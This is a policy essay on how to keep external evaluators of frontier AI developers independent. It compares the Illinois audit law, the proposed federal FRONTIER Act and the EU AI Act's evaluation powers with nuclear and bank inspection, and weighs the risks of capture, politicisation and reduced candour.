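Overseers paid from a pooled fund can still depend on the companies that pay into it. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, but the board relies on Meta for more money. Drug companies have paid fees towards the FDA's reviews of their products since 1992. The law requires the payments, but Congress has to renew the programme every five years, and the FDA negotiates the terms with the industry beforehand. Only a handful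 of companies would pay into a fund for AI evaluation, so it would need a permanent legal basis and a fee formula that they could not bargain over.

Legislators have found such schemes hard to pass. After the financial crisis, the US Senate voted for a board that would assign rating agencies to certain complex securities. The final law, passed in 2010, required the SEC to study the idea first, and the SEC never set up the board.

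### Illinois lets the developer choose

Compulsory evaluation has made more progress than third-party assignment. The table shows the main measures as they stood in early December 2026.

| Measure | Status | Must companies accept evaluation? | Who evaluates? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted; audits start in 2028 | Yes, every year | An auditor the developer hires |
| California SB 813 | Enacted | No | Evaluators recognised by the state |
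| Federal FRONTIER Act | Bill in the House | Yes, every six months | Evaluators licensed through the Commerce Department |
| EU code of practice | In use, but voluntary | Signatories only, with exceptions | External evaluators the developer appoints |
| EU AI Act | Commission's powers in force since August 2026 | Yes, if the Commission decides to evaluate | The Commission or experts it appoints |

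Illinois was the first American state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). New York had passed a similar requirement but dropped it after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

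The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to developers with annual revenues above $500 million that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A company that built an equally capable model with less computing than that would not need an audit. The auditor must be competent, the auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make the auditor's fee depend on the audit's result.

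The auditor must receive all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of documents the developer has published. Charnock and colleagues want companies to promise this access, but Illinois can enforce it. The developer may require the auditor to read files on site and may restrict note-taking.

An Illinois developer must be audited, but it still chooses the auditor, pays it and decides whether to hire it again, so it can look for a lenient one. The audit clause does not require anyone to recheck the auditor's work. Nor does it limit how many years in a row an auditor can serve, although Gujarat's old rules did.

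Within 30 days, the developer must also post a summary of the report and a copy with "appropriate redactions", and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency agency and attorney general. It may redact trade secrets, among other things, and must explain the redactions as far as it safely can. Even a copy that the attorney general requests may contain redactions.

The audit mainly tests whether the developer has followed the Act and its own safety framework, so a company could make the audit easier to pass by promising little in its framework. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, which gives a conscientious auditor room to be more critical. Late amendments clarified auditors' qualifications and the contents of an audit, partly in response to concerns from Anthropic, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*.

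Only the attorney general can enforce the Act. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) lists maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $3 million fine is 0.6 per cent of that. The leading developers earn far more, so they may care more about the publicity than the fine.

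### Proposals in Congress

The FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce Department license AI evaluators. It would also set uniform national standards for audits and incident reports, with stricter duties for larger developers (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July with supporters from both parties. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the broader Great American AI Act. OpenAI has endorsed it, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

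OpenAI's support does not prove that the bill is weak. Large companies may prefer one national audit to different rules in every state, and an audit that also binds their competitors puts them at less of a disadvantage than one they undergo alone. But licensing evaluators through the Commerce Department would give the administration influence over who may evaluate AI companies. A hostile commerce secretary could refuse a licence to an evaluator whose findings embarrassed the government or a favoured company.

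The bill that would require outside audits has little time left. It was one of eleven AI bills that cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends in early January will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft. Kalkar and colleagues report that it would have the government act only if an evaluation found an imminent risk of catastrophe, such as 50 or more deaths. They object that such a high threshold lets developers set the agenda and leaves out more common harms. An evaluator might also hesitate to report a serious but uncertain danger if the law covered only imminent catastrophes.

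### The European Commission's powers

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies that sign it to have qualified independent external evaluators test their most capable models. But a company can go without external evaluators if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it has searched for suitable evaluators and failed to appoint any. The company chooses the evaluators, so it can still favour those it expects to be lenient. It can also refuse to sign the code, as Meta did in 2025, though it must then show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act.

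The Commission's own powers depend much less on the companies' consent. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate a general-purpose model when a company's documents do not show whether the company complies with the Act, or to investigate serious risks across the EU. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. If a company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

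This arrangement reduces dependence on AI companies more than any other already in force. The Commission can choose the model, the timing and the evaluator, and it does not need a company's invitation to return. A private group such as METR could do the testing under the Commission's authority.

The AI Act may be harder to apply to models that a company uses only internally. It does not cover research, testing and development before a model is put on the market, and a company could argue that this exempts its internal models. The Commission must also weigh other interests, since it negotiates trade with the United States, where most of the leading developers are based.

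### Inspectors who never leave

Charnock and colleagues compare continuous assessment by embedded evaluators to resident inspection in other industries. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency maintains a continuous presence at banks with more than $500 billion in assets.

Federal rules guarantee nuclear inspectors the kind of access that AI companies have promised evaluators. A plant's operator must give inspectors immediate access, equivalent to what regular employees have. Its staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission employs and pays the inspectors, so the operator cannot replace one who finds too many faults.

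Inspectors can still miss serious faults. In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin lining. The damage had developed over several years while resident inspectors worked at the plant. The NRC had also let the operator delay an inspection shutdown by several weeks, and the agency's inspector general concluded that a wish to limit the company's costs had influenced that decision.

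Bank examiners can grow too close to the banks they supervise. A review that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York commissioned after the financial crisis criticised its supervisors for deferring to banks. One person told the reviewer that capture, in which supervisors start to serve the banks' interests, had set in within three weeks.

Regulators try to prevent this by restricting where inspectors and examiners can work. The NRC limits how long an inspector can stay at one plant, and a senior bank examiner must wait a year before taking a job at a bank they have supervised. Charnock and colleagues suggest similar rules for AI evaluators, but acknowledge that each new person would have to learn the company's systems and that there are few qualified people to rotate.

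They also suggest that colleagues who do not work at the company should review the embedded team's findings. This would be easier for METR than rotating its staff. But the reviewers would need to see the confidential evidence. If the contract let only the embedded team read it, the reviewers could check little more than the writing.

### Slow, inexpert or political overseers

Kalkar and colleagues put the average gap between a leading AI company's model releases at about two months. A company could therefore release nine more models before an audit as slow as GAO's 18-month review of DOGE was finished.

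A law can give an evaluator the right to enter a company and set a deadline for the company to answer its requests, while leaving the testing to specialists rather than officials. Resident evaluators would also save time, because they would already know the company's systems when something went wrong.

Salary limits make it hard for governments to compete with AI companies for specialists. Britain's institute has shown that a government can still recruit people able to find serious faults in leading models. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that the licensing body could be outside government, partly to avoid these limits and shifts in political control.

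Politics is the most serious of these objections, as the Ueland nomination and the British institute's temporary loss of access suggest. A government that can compel an AI company to admit evaluators may also be able to choose friendly ones or suppress their findings.

Having several evaluators would be safer than relying on a single authority. If Illinois, the European Commission and several private groups all examined the same company, no one government could silence them all. The duplication would cost money, and companies could reasonably ask the evaluators to share basic evidence. A federal law that replaced state audits would be cheaper, but it would give one administration more control over what the American public learned.

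### Whether compulsion would end candour

Engineers may speak less freely to someone who can punish their employer. Charnock and colleagues warn that staff might censor themselves or move sensitive discussions to channels evaluators cannot see, and that courts might order the release of documents once a company has shared them. The study of credit ratings that found issuer-paid agencies more accurate also suggests that companies tell more to reviewers they hire.

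If this happened, a compulsory evaluator might receive every document it had a right to and still learn less than METR learns from a friendly conversation. A legal right to information does not guarantee helpful answers, as GAO has found with agencies that answer late or only in part.

In American aviation, inspectors have legal powers over airlines, and pilots can also report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA, which does not regulate them. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents, so it encourages pilots to report mistakes without excusing the worst conduct.

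AI law could make a similar distinction. It could bar companies from firing an engineer who told an evaluator about a faulty monitor, and reduce the fine for a company that promptly fixed a fault it had disclosed. Illinois already exempts auditors' notes and unredacted reports held by the state from public records requests, which should make companies less afraid that documents they share will become public.

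Voluntary cooperation could continue alongside a legal minimum. Anthropic could still give METR more access than the law required, and METR could still publish reviews that the law didn't require. If Anthropic stopped inviting METR, some outside evaluator would still have a legal right of access. Compulsion is most likely to reduce candour at companies that cooperate now, because companies that admit no evaluators are not open with them in the first place.
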